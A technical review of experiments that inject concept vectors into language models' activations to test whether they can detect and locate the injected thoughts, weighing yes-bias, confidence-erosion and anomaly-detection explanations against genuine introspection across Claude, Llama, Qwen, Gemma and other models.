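All these figures describe models from 2025 or earlier, since Lindsey ran his experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since used a version of the injected-thoughts test on Sonnet 4.5. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of a model's internal state it can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each token in the vocabulary by measuring how changes at one layer affect the model's score for that token, at the current position or later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to find general tendencies to say a word rather than the effects of one prompt.

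Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought, then prefilled its reply with a claim to have detected one. Without any injection, the model's most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens already showed while the model was processing the question. When they injected the direction for a different word throughout the user's turn, the model named that word in most trials. With "lightning", the word appeared where the reply had to name the thought and not earlier, so the steering did not simply make the model say "lightning" at every opportunity.

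This rate is not comparable with Opus 4.1's 20% because the prefilled reply already contained the claim of detection, so the experiment tested only identification. The lens also selects directions because they make particular words more likely, so a high rate of correct naming is less surprising than the timing.

Gurnee and colleagues then made concept vectors with Lindsey's method and split each into a combination of up to 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They scaled both parts to the same size and injected them separately. With the lens part, the model named the concept correctly almost as often as it did with pure lens directions. With the remainder, it rarely did, even at several times the strength. When they prevented the remainder from changing the relevant lens directions in later layers, its effect nearly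 vanished.

A standard concept vector may therefore disturb the model much more than is needed for the model to name the concept. If the lens part holds about 6.5% of the vector's squared length, it is √0.065, or roughly a quarter, as long as the full vector. Injecting only this part, without rescaling it, might preserve much of the naming effect while disturbing the model far less. It might not preserve unprompted detection, which may depend on the part of the vector that the model cannot put into words.

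Researchers outside Anthropic cannot run these tests on Claude because they have no access to its activations. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated existing injection experiments on many other models and called the overall results "fairly messy". He argues that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in models with downloadable weights, and that researchers with access to the leading companies' models now have to show that those models are different.

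## When steered models also say yes to unrelated questions

Injection may also raise the score of "yes" whatever the question is. Lindsey counted Opus 4.1's answers to 20 unrelated questions and found no such bias. Researchers who work with open models can read the logits directly. In several of these models, they found that the logits for a question about injected thoughts and for plain factual questions moved together.

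### Does one plus one make three?

In *Introspection or confusion?* (2025), Victor Godet tried a simplified version of Lindsey's test on Mistral-Small-Instruct, a 22-billion-parameter model. He asked it, "Do you detect an injected thought? Answer only by 'Yes' or 'No'." He took the difference between the model's activations for a greeting in capitals and the same greeting in ordinary type, then scaled this vector and added it at the last token of the prompt. The model always answered "No" without the vector but sometimes answered "Yes" with it, and random vectors had a similar effect.

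Godet then asked the steered model, "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" It sometimes answered "Yes" to that too. As he raised the steering strength, the logit difference rose similarly on both questions, and it also varied from layer to layer in the same pattern. Smaller Qwen and Llama models, some with a billion parameters or fewer, did the same.

At a strength of about 6, though, the model answered "Yes" about the injected thought and "No" about the sum. Anyone who tested only that strength would have concluded that the injection affected the introspective question alone. But an equal shift on both questions can produce different answers. Suppose the logit difference starts at −3 for the introspective question and −6 for the sum, and injection adds 4 to both. The model then answers "Yes" to the first (+1) and "No" to the second (−2).

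Godet attributes this to the model being confused. A generic disturbance shouldn't favor either answer, so it should leave the logit difference near zero on average. If a question's logit difference starts far below zero, it will therefore usually rise. He adds that his experiments have "no bearing on larger models".

A commenter repeated the test on two Gemma 2 models, using vectors made in Lindsey's way, and got mixed results. Injecting "water" affected the answers to both questions similarly. Injecting "sandwich" flipped the detection answer to "yes" at strengths that left the answer about the sum unchanged. In the 27B model, injecting "logic" pushed the detection answer towards "yes" while the control answer stayed below its baseline. A uniform shift could not produce that result. Each plot covers a single concept, so the plots show that exceptions exist but not how common they are.

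### Four thousand runs on Llama

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured the effect more systematically in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They told the model that they might inject a thought at a certain sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and asked whether it had detected one. They added the vector only on the tokens of that sentence, so the steering had stopped by the time the model answered. Every vector had length 1, so α is the length of the added vector. They tested every combination of eight layers, five strengths, ten concepts and ten sentences, for a total of 4,000 runs.

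Without injection, the logit difference averaged −3.96, a clear preference for "no". Hahami and colleagues subtracted this baseline and used the result to score detection. By this measure, the model reached 97.3% accuracy when they injected at layer 0 with strength 5, compared with 50% for chance.

The 97% figure shows that injection moved the model in the right direction very consistently, not that the model said "yes" 97% of the time. At that setting, injection raised the logit difference by 3.19 on average, from −3.96 to −0.77, so "no" was typically still the more likely answer.

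It moved the model just as far on questions that had nothing to do with injection. When Hahami and colleagues injected the same vectors and asked, for example, whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, the logit difference at layer 0 and strength 5 rose by 3.22. The match held at every layer:

| Injection layer | Mean shift, detection question | Mean shift, factual questions | Detection accuracy at strength 5 |
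|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 | 97.3% |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 | 70.1% |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 | 59.0% |
| 16 | −0.38 | −0.37 | 51.3% |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 | 49.8% |

Across the 40 combinations of layer and strength, the detection shift and the factual shift had a correlation of 0.999. Their sizes are stronger evidence, because the two shifts would also correlate perfectly if the detection shift were always twice as large. On average, they differed by 0.01 logits, in the opposite direction from what introspection would predict.

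On average, only the two earliest layers tested fit Hahami and colleagues' description of a model that becomes more likely to say "yes" to any yes-or-no question. From layer 8 onwards, the mean shift was slightly negative.

So the yes-or-no question gives no evidence of introspection in this model. The model may still have had some information about the injection, since in the same paper it could often identify which of ten sentences the researchers had altered. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) repeats the correlation and suggests that larger models may not have this problem. An appendix treats the same figures as evidence against a yes-bias, but equal shifts cannot be evidence against one.

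### What a count of answers can hide

Lindsey's control and the Llama experiment appear to disagree, but they measure different things. Lindsey counted answers, whereas Hahami and colleagues measured logits. If "yes" and "no" are the only options and d is the logit difference, the probability of "yes" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

From the Llama baseline of −3.96, a shift of +3.19 raises the probability of "yes" from about 2% to 32%. For a question that the model answers "no" to more confidently, at −10, the same shift raises it from 0.005% to 0.1%. The odds of "yes" rise 24-fold in both cases, but in 100 sampled answers to each question, a researcher would see about 32 "yes" answers to the first and, nine times out of ten, none to the second.

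In *Introspection or entropy?* (2026), Sridharan makes this argument against Lindsey's control. If Opus 4.1's log-odds of saying "yes" started at −5 on the detection question and −10 on the unrelated ones, and injection added 4 to both, it would answer "yes" about the injected thought 27% of the time. It would answer "yes" to an unrelated question only about once in 400 answers, so Lindsey's count would be the same.

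If the unrelated questions also started at about −5, he would have noticed the shift at once. So his control rules out a uniform push only to the extent that Claude's "no" is about as confident on those questions as on the detection question. Claude may well be less certain on the half of the questions that were about Claude itself, which would make the control somewhat better than one that only asked about plain facts. Only Anthropic can look up the logits to check.

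### Fourteen open models

Sridharan compared the logits in 14 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. He injected 50 concepts at seven depths and five strengths, then asked for a one-word answer either to "Did you detect an injected thought?" or to a factual question such as "Is the Earth flat?" He measured the logit difference at the first token of the answer, before the model had written anything. His introspection score is

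score = shift on the detection question − shift on the factual questions

The mean score was +0.013 logits, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to +0.163. This resembles the result for Llama-3.1-8B, but here large positive and negative effects cancel out in the average. Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama-3B +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B −2.83.

The interval is also too narrow for 14 models that differ this much. If each model counts as one observation, those four scores alone widen it to at least one logit on either side of the mean. The average is therefore a poor guide to how another model would behave.

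The score of +4.14 is high, and means that injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by a factor about 60 times larger on the detection question than on the factual ones. But it comes from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and a much larger model from the same family scored −2.83. If the score measured an ability that grows with general capability, we would expect the larger model to score higher.

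Sridharan could largely predict the shifts from how sure the model was before steering. The logit difference rose a lot on questions where it had been strongly negative, and less where it had been closer to zero.

### A pull towards uncertainty

A plain yes-bias would add the same amount to every question. If d is the logit difference without injection and d′ the difference with it, then

d′ = d + b

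where b depends on the vector, layer and strength but not on the question. Sridharan proposes instead that injection weakens the model's preference, whichever answer it prefers. In its simplest form this means

d′ = (1 − k)d

with k between 0 and 1. If k is 0.4, a firm "no" at −10 rises by 4, a hesitant "no" at −2 rises by 0.8, and a firm "yes" at +10 falls by 4.

Qwen-32B shows how a large score can arise this way without any introspection. In Sridharan's data, it started at −2.4 on the detection question and −8.9 on the factual ones, and injection raised these by 0.72 and 3.55. Moving −8.9 by 3.55 requires a k of about 0.4. The same k would move −2.4 by 0.96, which is close to the observed 0.72. Most of this model's score of −2.83 therefore follows from its two starting points. By the same reasoning, a model that starts with a stronger "no" on the detection question than on the factual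 ones would get a positive score.

The idea that injection erodes confidence also fits the results at higher injection strengths. In three Qwen models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, stronger injection lowered the score because the factual shift grew faster than the detection shift. Eroding confidence should widen the gap between the two shifts in any model that starts out surer of the facts than of the absence of an injection, as all three did. If the models were instead recognizing a signal from the injection, one might expect a stronger signal to raise the score.

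The Llama-3.1-8B result fits a constant b more naturally. Erosion would produce equal shifts only if the factual questions also started near −3.96.

### Turning the questions around

All the questions so far had "no" as their usual answer, so a yes-bias and a loss of confidence would both move them up. To separate the two, Sridharan reversed the questions. He asked "Is the Earth round?" instead of "Is the Earth flat?", and "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" instead of asking whether the model had detected something. The possible explanations then lead to different expectations:

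| Question | Plain yes-bias | Loss of confidence | Detection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you detect an injected thought? | towards yes | towards yes | towards yes |
| Is the Earth flat? | towards yes | towards yes | no change |
| Was this a control trial? | towards yes | towards no, if the model starts at yes | towards no |
| Is the Earth round? | towards yes | towards no | no change |

The results were mixed. In Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B, answers to questions about obvious truths moved strongly towards "no", which a simple bias towards "yes" cannot explain. Qwen-235B moved towards "no" on both kinds of question. Its answer about the control trial would have looked introspective if Sridharan had not also asked about the Earth.

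Other models behaved differently. Gemma-1B moved towards "yes" on every question, as a plain yes-bias would predict. With a concept injected, Qwen-14B lost confidence on the factual questions but became much more inclined to say that the trial was a control. Mistral-123B moved in the correct direction on the control-trial question and towards "yes" on the factual ones. A loss of confidence does not explain that factual shift, and it does not easily explain the contrast between the two. Of the results that Sridharan describes individually, Mistral-123B's looks most like detection. He suspects that a question mentioning control trials and the absence of an injection simply confuses some models.

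The pattern became clearer when he stopped averaging by model and plotted the change in each question's logit difference against its starting value. Large differences shrank, whether they were positive or negative. A logit computed in one pass through the model has no sampling noise, so the result can't be explained by noisy starting values, which can produce this kind of slope in plots of change against starting value.

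### Asking about the wrong concept

In the tests above, the detection question and the factual question differ in wording, in subject and in how sure the model is of the answer. Sridharan's mismatch test avoids this by keeping the question fixed. He told the model that he might have injected a thought about oceans and asked whether it had detected one. In one condition he injected the "oceans" vector, and in another he injected the vector for a distant concept, such as "masquerades". For each word, he chose the five concepts whose vectors differed most in direction from its own. This resembles the harsher test from the discussion of Morris and Plunkett's post.

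Both conditions use the same question, so they start from the same logit difference, and a general loss of confidence should affect them about equally. A model that recognizes oceans should lean towards "yes" much more when steered with the oceans vector than with a different one. None of the 14 models showed a significant gap. In most of them, the matching vector produced a stronger lean towards "yes" than the non-matching ones for about half of the 50 concepts, as expected by chance.

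This is Sridharan's strongest evidence, partly because a positive result would have been easy to get by accident. The prompt contains the word "oceans", so a vector that activates the same representation might have made a "yes" more likely through simple association, but it produced no measurable increase.

Sridharan concludes that the models fail two of Lindsey's criteria, metacognitive representation and internality. The result counts against a representation of the specific thought, but it doesn't show that the models fail internality, because at the first token a model has no output of its own to infer anything from. A model that noticed an abnormality without recognizing its content would also give the same answer in both conditions, and its "yes" could still have an internal cause.

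Averaging may also have hidden an effect that appears at only a few settings. In Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1's success rate peaked sharply at one layer and at two strengths. Sridharan averages over 35 combinations of depth and strength, including injection at the end of the network, where no layers remain to process the injected concept. If a model distinguished the concepts by 2 logits at one combination and not at all at the others, its average gap would be 0.06 logits.

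Sridharan attributes the "yes" to a loss of confidence and the correct name to topic leakage, in which steering supplies the word.

### Why confidence might fall

Sridharan offers several possible mechanisms but does not test them. One is that injection moves the residual stream outside the range that later layers normally receive, so that they produce a flatter distribution over answers. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives a more exact reason for very strong injections. Before a transformer computes its logits, it rescales the final vector to a standard size, an operation called layer normalization (LN). When α is large enough, the original state h hardly matters beside αv, so

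LN(h + αv) ≈ LN(v)

and the logits stop depending on the prompt. Every question then ends up with the same logit difference,

LN(v) · (u(yes) − u(no))

where u(yes) and u(no) are again the directions in which the output matrix reads off the two words. This value is positive for some vectors and negative for others. If concept vectors have no general connection with "yes" or "no", the values will average out near zero.

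A single vector may therefore pull the answers to all questions towards a point on the "yes" side, even if the average over 50 vectors looks like a pull towards uncertainty. That would also explain how the model can come to prefer "yes". In its simplest form, loss of confidence can at most make "yes" and "no" equally likely, so a model that always chose the most likely word would still say "no". Lindsey produced his published transcripts at temperature 0, so the model always chose the most likely word, and in the successful ones Opus 4.1 still claimed to detect a thought. Explaining those replies requires either a vector that favors such a claim or some form of detection.

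This derivation assumes that the researcher adds the vector on the token where the model gives its answer, and at strengths that would ruin most longer replies. It does not cover the Llama-3.1-8B experiment, where the steering stopped at the end of the sentence. The effect there had to reach the answer from the altered sentence through attention, and it is not obvious why it would then shift all questions by the same amount. It is also unclear how far the loss of confidence extends. A smaller difference between two logits need not mean that the model is less certain about everything, so Sridharan suggests testing multiple-choice questions and measuring the entropy of the whole next-word distribution.

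### Was the steering still on?

An author of the cached-injection study replied that Sridharan had run a different experiment. The author had checked Sridharan's code and found that it steered every token from the injection point onwards, including the answer, whereas Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had switched the vector off before asking. The author thought the continued steering was almost certainly the source of the noise in Sridharan's logits, and said it also made a correct name worthless as evidence.

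The objection limits what we can conclude about cached injection from Sridharan's results. But those results still apply to Lindsey's main experiment, in which the steering also continues throughout the reply. Switching the vector off evidently does not guarantee a clean result, because Hahami and colleagues had stopped steering by the time Llama answered and still found equal shifts.

The answers also depend on steering strength. In an earlier exchange with Godet, the same group reported that at 25 times their usual strength, the model said "yes" half the time to both the detection question and the controls, as would be expected from a complete loss of confidence. At their usual strength, they saw no such confusion on the controls.

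The published controls compare probabilities, so the earlier arithmetic applies to them. When the prompt described the injection correctly and explained how a model might detect it, injection raised the probability of "yes" to the detection question from 0.8% to 39.9%, a shift of about 4.4 logits. On questions with an obvious answer, it changed the probability by less than 0.2 percentage points. But if "yes" starts at −12 logits on such a question, adding 4.4 raises its probability to only 0.05%, a change well below 0.2 points. The controls therefore cannot rule out that injection raises the "yes" logit by the same amount on every question.

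The probability of a "yes" shifts much more easily on questions without a clear answer. A shift of 4.4 logits would raise it from 50% to nearly 99% on a question such as "Does pineapple belong on pizza?" On average, it moved by no more than 8 percentage points on these questions, which is good evidence against a plain yes-bias in this model. However, these questions can't be used to detect a loss of confidence, because a model that starts at 50% is already as uncertain as it can be.

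The most informative controls are therefore the questions that the model tends to get wrong, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", because the model is not confident in the correct answer, "no". Injection shifted the answers to these questions by up to 25.8 points, and under several of the prompts by more than it shifted the answer to the detection question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that injection may interact with uncertainty. However, there are only four such questions, and the detection question had a larger maximum shift across the same prompts, at 39.1 points. A cleaner comparison would report logit differences and match the control questions to the detection question by their values before injection.

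### Larger models

Hahami and colleagues leave open whether introspection appears only in larger models or whether earlier experiments needed stricter controls. The results do not follow model size consistently. Sridharan's sample includes Qwen-235B, in which injection weakened correct answers about plain facts. Yet Lederman and Mahowald found little general yes-bias in a separate test of a Qwen model of that size and in Llama 3.1 405B. In the Llama model, the logit lens showed that injection made "yes" less likely on factual questions.

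None of these experiments included Claude. In the comments on *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* (2026), which reports a failed attempt to reproduce Lindsey's result, another commenter argued that the mismatch test on Claude would be decisive, and that only someone at Anthropic could run it. Sridharan agreed, though he regards the large open models as evidence for his view.

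Godet had attributed the whole effect in small models to noise, but he changed his mind after running another experiment. He injected a concept into one of five sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. A general tendency to say "yes" would not help the model answer that question.

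## Asking which passage was altered

In *Introspection via localization* (2025), Godet prompts a model with five short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and adds a concept vector to the tokens of one of them. He also writes the start of the model's reply, "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE", and takes the next token as the answer. Since the "yes" is the same on every trial, only the sentence number can be right or wrong.

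Neither of the distortions found with yes-or-no questions can produce the right number. Suppose injection adds a constant b to the logit of every answer and also shrinks the differences between them by a factor of 1 − k. If ℓ(j) is the logit of sentence number j without injection, then with injection it becomes

ℓ′(j) = (1 − k) ℓ(j) + b

For any k below 1, the number that had the highest logit before still has it afterwards. A vector could also favor one particular number, such as "3". To allow for this, Godet injects the same vector into each of the five sentences in turn, so a model that always answers "3" scores at chance, or one in five. Garbled processing would lower the score, so he doesn't need a judge to check coherence.

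Godet tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters, injecting a quarter of the way through each network. Accuracy rose above chance at around one billion parameters and improved steadily with size. Gemma 3 27B reached 98% at its best layer, the 18th of 62, though on only 50 predictions. Because the test doesn't require models to say that they detected an injection, Godet suggests that they may detect injections they are unwilling to report. He concludes that there is "no way to fake high accuracy on this task".

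### Which sentence, and which injection was stronger

Hahami and colleagues gave a ten-sentence version of the test to Llama-3.1-8B, the model whose yes-or-no answers had been uninformative. With an injection of strength 5 at layer 2, it named the right sentence 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Accuracy was 76% at layer 3 with the same strength and 65% at layer 4 with strength 8. These are among the best results from 77 combinations of layer and strength, but each is based on at least 500 predictions, so selecting the best results cannot explain such a large gap over chance. Accuracy was even higher for some concepts, and the model made no errors in 50 trials with the "Illusions" vector at layer 1 and strength 2.

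In a second task, they altered two sentences with the same vector at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. Then they swapped the strengths and asked again, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. They also measured the model's preference between answering "1" and "2" without injection and subtracted it. At layer 3, accuracy was 83% for strengths 3 and 7.

Hahami and colleagues interpret this as graded sensitivity, because accuracy was lower for strengths 3 and 5, which are closer together. Strengths 2 and 6 are as far apart as 3 and 7, but accuracy for 2 and 6 was 73%, so the size of the difference is not the only factor. Both sentences are disturbed in each case, so the model cannot succeed just by detecting a disturbance. Some part of it has to respond more to the larger disturbance.

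Both abilities disappear when the injection is made in later layers. Localization was at or below chance from layer 11 onwards, and strength comparison averaged 47% over layers 15 to 30.

### Why late injections fail

To explain the collapse, Hahami and colleagues followed an injection at layer 2 through the network. Each attention layer in this model contains 32 heads, and each head separately computes how much attention goes to each earlier token. For every head, the researchers measured how the injection changed attention from the last token of the prompt to each of five sentences. In layer 3, attention shifted most towards the altered sentence in all 32 heads on every trial. By layers 20 to 31, this happened in the average head 37% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

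The answer took longer to form. When they applied the logit lens to the last token, the right number ranked first in 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. Meanwhile, the residual stream moved back towards its usual course, and the part of the disturbance along the injected direction shrank exponentially from layer to layer. Their explanation is that attention carries the disturbance to the last token, and later layers gradually turn it into an answer. A late injection leaves too few layers for this, and the residual stream's return to its usual course weakens whatever signal there is.

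The shortage of layers is a convincing reason. The recovery is less convincing, because an early injection passes through more of it than a late one and still succeeds. Activation length may also matter, since activations usually grow longer with depth and a vector of fixed length therefore disturbs a late layer less. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured a median activation length of about 2.5 at layer 2 of the same Llama model, so strength 5 added a vector about twice as long as the activation there. Hahami and colleagues tried strengths up to 20, which should have made up for at least part of the growth in activation length at later layers.

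### Training models to find the injection

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami and colleagues repeated the yes-or-no control, then gave six models the two tasks that a yes-bias cannot affect. With five sentences and each model's best setting, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model located the injection about as often as chance, the 3-billion model 65% of the time, and the 8-billion model 88%. When comparing the strengths of abstract concepts, Gemma 4 models with 2, 4 and 26 billion parameters were right about 85%, 90% and 95% of the time, respectively.

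Next they trained the Llama models on the ten-sentence task. On each training example they injected a vector into one sentence, varying the layer and strength, and rewarded the model for giving the right number. They tested on concepts that the model had not been trained on and averaged over all layers and strengths, including settings where localization normally fails:

| Model | Before training | After training on concept vectors | After training on random noise |
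|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 16.8% |

Varying the injection layer during training mattered a lot. The smallest model reached only 28.2% when trained with injections always at layer 3. Its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell slightly, from 49.1% to 46.7%.

They also report that the training carried over to strength comparison, where the smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Because of the swap, a model with no information about strength would score 50% on this task. The untrained model's 30.2% suggests that it tended to choose the weaker injection, and training brought its average to about chance. The best single setting is better evidence of transfer, since accuracy there rose from 49.9% to 100%, although the trained model must then have scored below 50% at many other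 settings.

This kind of training rewards the model for giving the right number, however it arrives at the answer. The training shows that a small model can learn to use a signal it had been ignoring, but not whether that signal is more than a disturbance at one place in the text.

### Ten words and the option of "none"

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) restored the option of denying an injection. The prompt lists ten labeled words. The researchers alter the state at one word or at none, and the model must answer with a label or "none". As in the earlier tests, they read the answer from the logits at the first output token.

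They set the strength relative to the activation they were changing:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

where v has length 1, so α = 3 adds a vector three times as long as the original state. For each model they chose the layer and strength that gave the best localization on separate calibration data. The chosen strengths were 3, 6 and 5. If v is roughly at right angles to h, the cosine between the old and new states is 1/√(1 + α²), or about 0.32, 0.16 and 0.20. Very little of the word's original state is left in the direction of the new one.

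A model could do well on such a list by habitually linking labels to positions, for example by always expecting "7" in the eighth position of a list numbered from 0. So Zou and colleagues also shuffled the labels and repeated the test with letters and number words instead of digits.

| Model | Layer, strength | Digits in order | Digits shuffled | Mean of six label sets | "None" when nothing was injected (mean) |
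|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3, 3 | 48.3% | 44.5% | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0, 6 | 71.6% | 35.7% | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0, 5 | 84.2% | 62.4% | 66.0% | 87.8% |

All three models beat the 10% expected from random guessing among the labels, whatever the order. Llama's results are the least reliable because, with shuffled digits, it answered "none" on only 13% of the 30 prompts without injection and claimed an injection on the rest.

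The accuracies are also higher than they would be for an average concept, because Zou and colleagues selected concepts that each model localized well. They screened most of each model's English vocabulary, kept the 300 words whose vectors the model localized best, and tested it on 100 of them. They used separate lists of words for the screening and the test, so the accuracies are sound for these concepts.

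As a control, Zou and colleagues replaced a word in the list with the concept word or a random word, and injected nothing. The models picked out the replacement in 1–11% of trials, so reading the concept's name is not enough for them to pick it out. However, the list already consists of unrelated words, so one more hardly stands out. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this control does not test how the models respond to semantic anomalies in general.

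### Gates and routers

To find out what produces these answers, Zou and colleagues replaced the outputs of selected attention heads in one run with the outputs of the same heads in another. They first searched the middle layers for a group of 32 heads that controls whether the model names a position at all. When they gave these "gate heads" their values from an injected run, the model began to name positions in runs without injection. For the reverse test, they separately selected a second group that partly overlapped the first. When they gave these heads their values from a run without injection, the model mostly answered "none" in injected runs.

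One or two "router heads" in a later layer help to select the position. When Zou and colleagues forced these heads to attend to a different word, the models most often answered with that word's label, though the effect was weaker in Gemma. The researchers also combined gate outputs from an injection at one word with router outputs from an injection at another. The models named the word from the router outputs' run in 38–40% of trials and the word from the gate outputs' run in 3–5%. When the gate heads were set to their normal values in runs with an injection, router outputs could not fully restore the reports.

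In Llama-3.1-8B the router head is in layer 17, so it cannot read an injection made above that layer. This fits the failure of late injections in the same model, although localization had already collapsed by layer 11.

Macar and colleagues describe a similar two-stage division in a larger Gemma model. Zou and colleagues argue that the gate is evidence against the disturbance being translated directly into a label, and so indirectly supports Lindsey's metacognitive criterion. They do not regard anomaly detection as a rival explanation, since a report of an anomaly can be grounded and internal. But a gate that opens for certain kinds of abnormal state would behave the same way in these experiments without needing to represent the abnormality as a thought.

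### What random directions add

Zou and colleagues also injected random directions of the same length as the concept vectors. With digit labels in order, Qwen named the right position in 0.8% of trials, Llama in 6.7% and Gemma in none. The models claimed an injection about as often as when nothing was injected. Zou and colleagues conclude that the mechanism responds to what was injected, "not merely *that* something was".

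These rates are below the 10% chance level mainly because the models usually answered "none". When Qwen and Llama did name a position, they were right more often than chance. Qwen named a position in 3.4% of trials and the correct one in 0.8%, so it was right about a quarter of the time when it named one. Llama named one in 24.9% of trials and was right in 27% of those. If the random vectors had given no information about their location, both accuracies should be near 10%. Gemma named a position in 4.6% of trials and was never right, which is also far from 10%. Perhaps the injection overwrote whatever had made a particular word look suspicious.

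Models locate random directions more often when they can't answer "none". Rubin and colleagues gave a base model, OLMo 3 32B, nine sentences and required it to choose the one with the injection. When they injected vectors at layer 6 that were four times as long as a typical activation, the model chose correctly in 42.8% of trials with concept vectors and 32.6% with random directions. Chance was 11.1%.

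Models can even get perfect scores when the disturbance is meaningless noise. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, showed eight models two copies of a sentence and disturbed the activations for one of them. They either added random noise to the outputs of every layer or used dropout, which sets a random share of the values to zero. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model picked the disturbed copy at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. Their task is easier than Zou and colleagues' because it has two options instead of eleven and the disturbance covers a whole sentence and every layer. Still, models can clearly locate a disturbance without an injected concept.

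As in Lindsey's experiment, the random directions do rule out a detector that responds only to the length of the change. But the effect of a local disturbance can also depend on its direction. An attention head scores an earlier token by comparing its own query, q, with the token's key. If the key is W h, where W is a fixed matrix and d is the key's length in numbers, then adding αv to h changes the score by

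Δs = α q · (W v) / √d

leaving normalization aside. If this is positive, the head attends more to the altered passage and copies more from it, which may include its number. For a random v, the product q · (W v) will usually be small, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. A concept vector, which lies along directions that the network uses, has a better chance of matching a query. The model could then locate "bread" and miss a random vector without representing either of them as something that does not belong.

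Zou and colleagues compared concepts that the models localized well with concepts they localized poorly. The main change in the gate heads' keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times larger for the first group, while the part of the change aligned with the query was 1.20 to 1.80 times larger. Whether the model reports an injection thus depends in part on how well the change matches these heads' queries. Their random directions were also at a disadvantage because, unlike the concepts, they had not been screened for good localization.

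### A passage that stands out

Models do not choose an altered passage whatever the question. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed one of two sentences and asked an ordinary question, such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always chose the disturbed sentence would be right half the time. Over a range of strengths, the models answered these questions with more than 95% accuracy, and within that range most of them could also find the disturbance. Most of the models did not assign the disturbed sentences a lower probability, so they were not just choosing the less likely text. When Godet asked "Which sentence do you prefer?", the steered sentence was chosen no more often than chance.

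However, some questions that have nothing to do with injected thoughts also lead the model to pick the steered sentence. A commenter on Godet's post repeated his test on Qwen2.5-14B with other questions. The model chose the steered sentence 89% of the time when asked about an injected thought, 90% when asked which sentence was most abstract and 80% when asked which one stood out, but only 1% when asked which was most concrete. Godet had made his vectors from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may well make a sentence more abstract. The model could then pick the steered sentence as the most likely place for an injected thought because it reads as oddly abstract. Godet took the result as confirmation of some introspective awareness, because he thought it made sense for a model to perceive an injected thought as abstract or as standing out.

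Another commenter changed the text instead of the activations. Qwen named a sentence with typos as the one with the injected thought in every trial, and a sentence in French in 87% of trials. When the list contained both a steered sentence and a misspelled one, 94% of answers named the misspelled sentence and 6% the steered one. Telling the model that one sentence might be a decoy hardly changed this. High accuracy on Godet's task does show that something about the altered activations affected the answer, but these results suggest that the model was looking for the oddest sentence and usually picked the injected one because nothing else in the list was odd.

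Finding the altered sentence may also be an easy task for a network. Rubin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, to identify the altered sentence from the activations at the prompt's last token. They used OLMo 3 32B because its developers released versions from throughout its training. When they injected at layer 0 a vector four times as long as a typical activation, the probe was right 98.3% of the time early in the model's training, while the model's own answers were still at chance. In the finished base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

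Before training, when the weights were still random, the probe found the altered sentence in 37.2% of trials. In separate tests on random networks, the trace was still detectable after 256 more tokens of unrelated text, with 21.5% accuracy for very strong injections. A random network has learned nothing, so the architecture alone must carry some of the information to the last token, and training adds the ability to turn that information into an answer.

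The probe doesn't show that the model uses the same signal, as Rubin and colleagues point out. But when a weighted sum can find the altered sentence almost every time, a model's success at the same task is weak evidence that it can inspect its own processing more generally. Accuracy also depends on the injection layer. The finished model scored 89.6% with the injection at layer 0 but only 37.7% at layer 6, so a low score at one layer doesn't show that a model can't localize injections.

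## Switching steering off before the question is asked

Even a random network can carry a trace of a strong injection across hundreds of unrelated tokens. A researcher can therefore stop steering before asking the model about the injection, whereas Lindsey kept steering throughout the reply. In 2025, vgel (Pearson-Vogel) tried this in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, using the concepts "cat" and "bread". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues extended the pilot to nine concepts, 24 prompts and two larger models.

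### A trial in two turns

In the first message, the researcher explains that he can inject "thoughts" and that a concept has been injected into this message and the next. The second message is a reply that the researchers write for the model, containing only a pair of brackets, "{ }". While the model processes these two messages, the researchers add the concept vector at each of layers 21 to 42, at strength 20, and the software caches the resulting keys and values.

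Then they remove the vector and add a second message asking whether the model detects an injected thought. They start the model's answer with "The answer is" and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the next token. A control run uses the same text but never applies the vector.

At strength 20, steering changes what this model talks about without garbling its text. When vgel kept the "cat" vector on during a reply, the model wrote fluently that it was thinking about "adorable and intelligent creatures known as cats".

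Switching steering off before the question is asked rules out two of the artifacts in Lindsey's test. The model can't infer the injection from its own odd text, because it has written nothing and the transcript is identical in both runs. The vector also can't directly affect the scores of "yes" or "cat" at the answer token, because it is no longer being added.

### What stays in the cache

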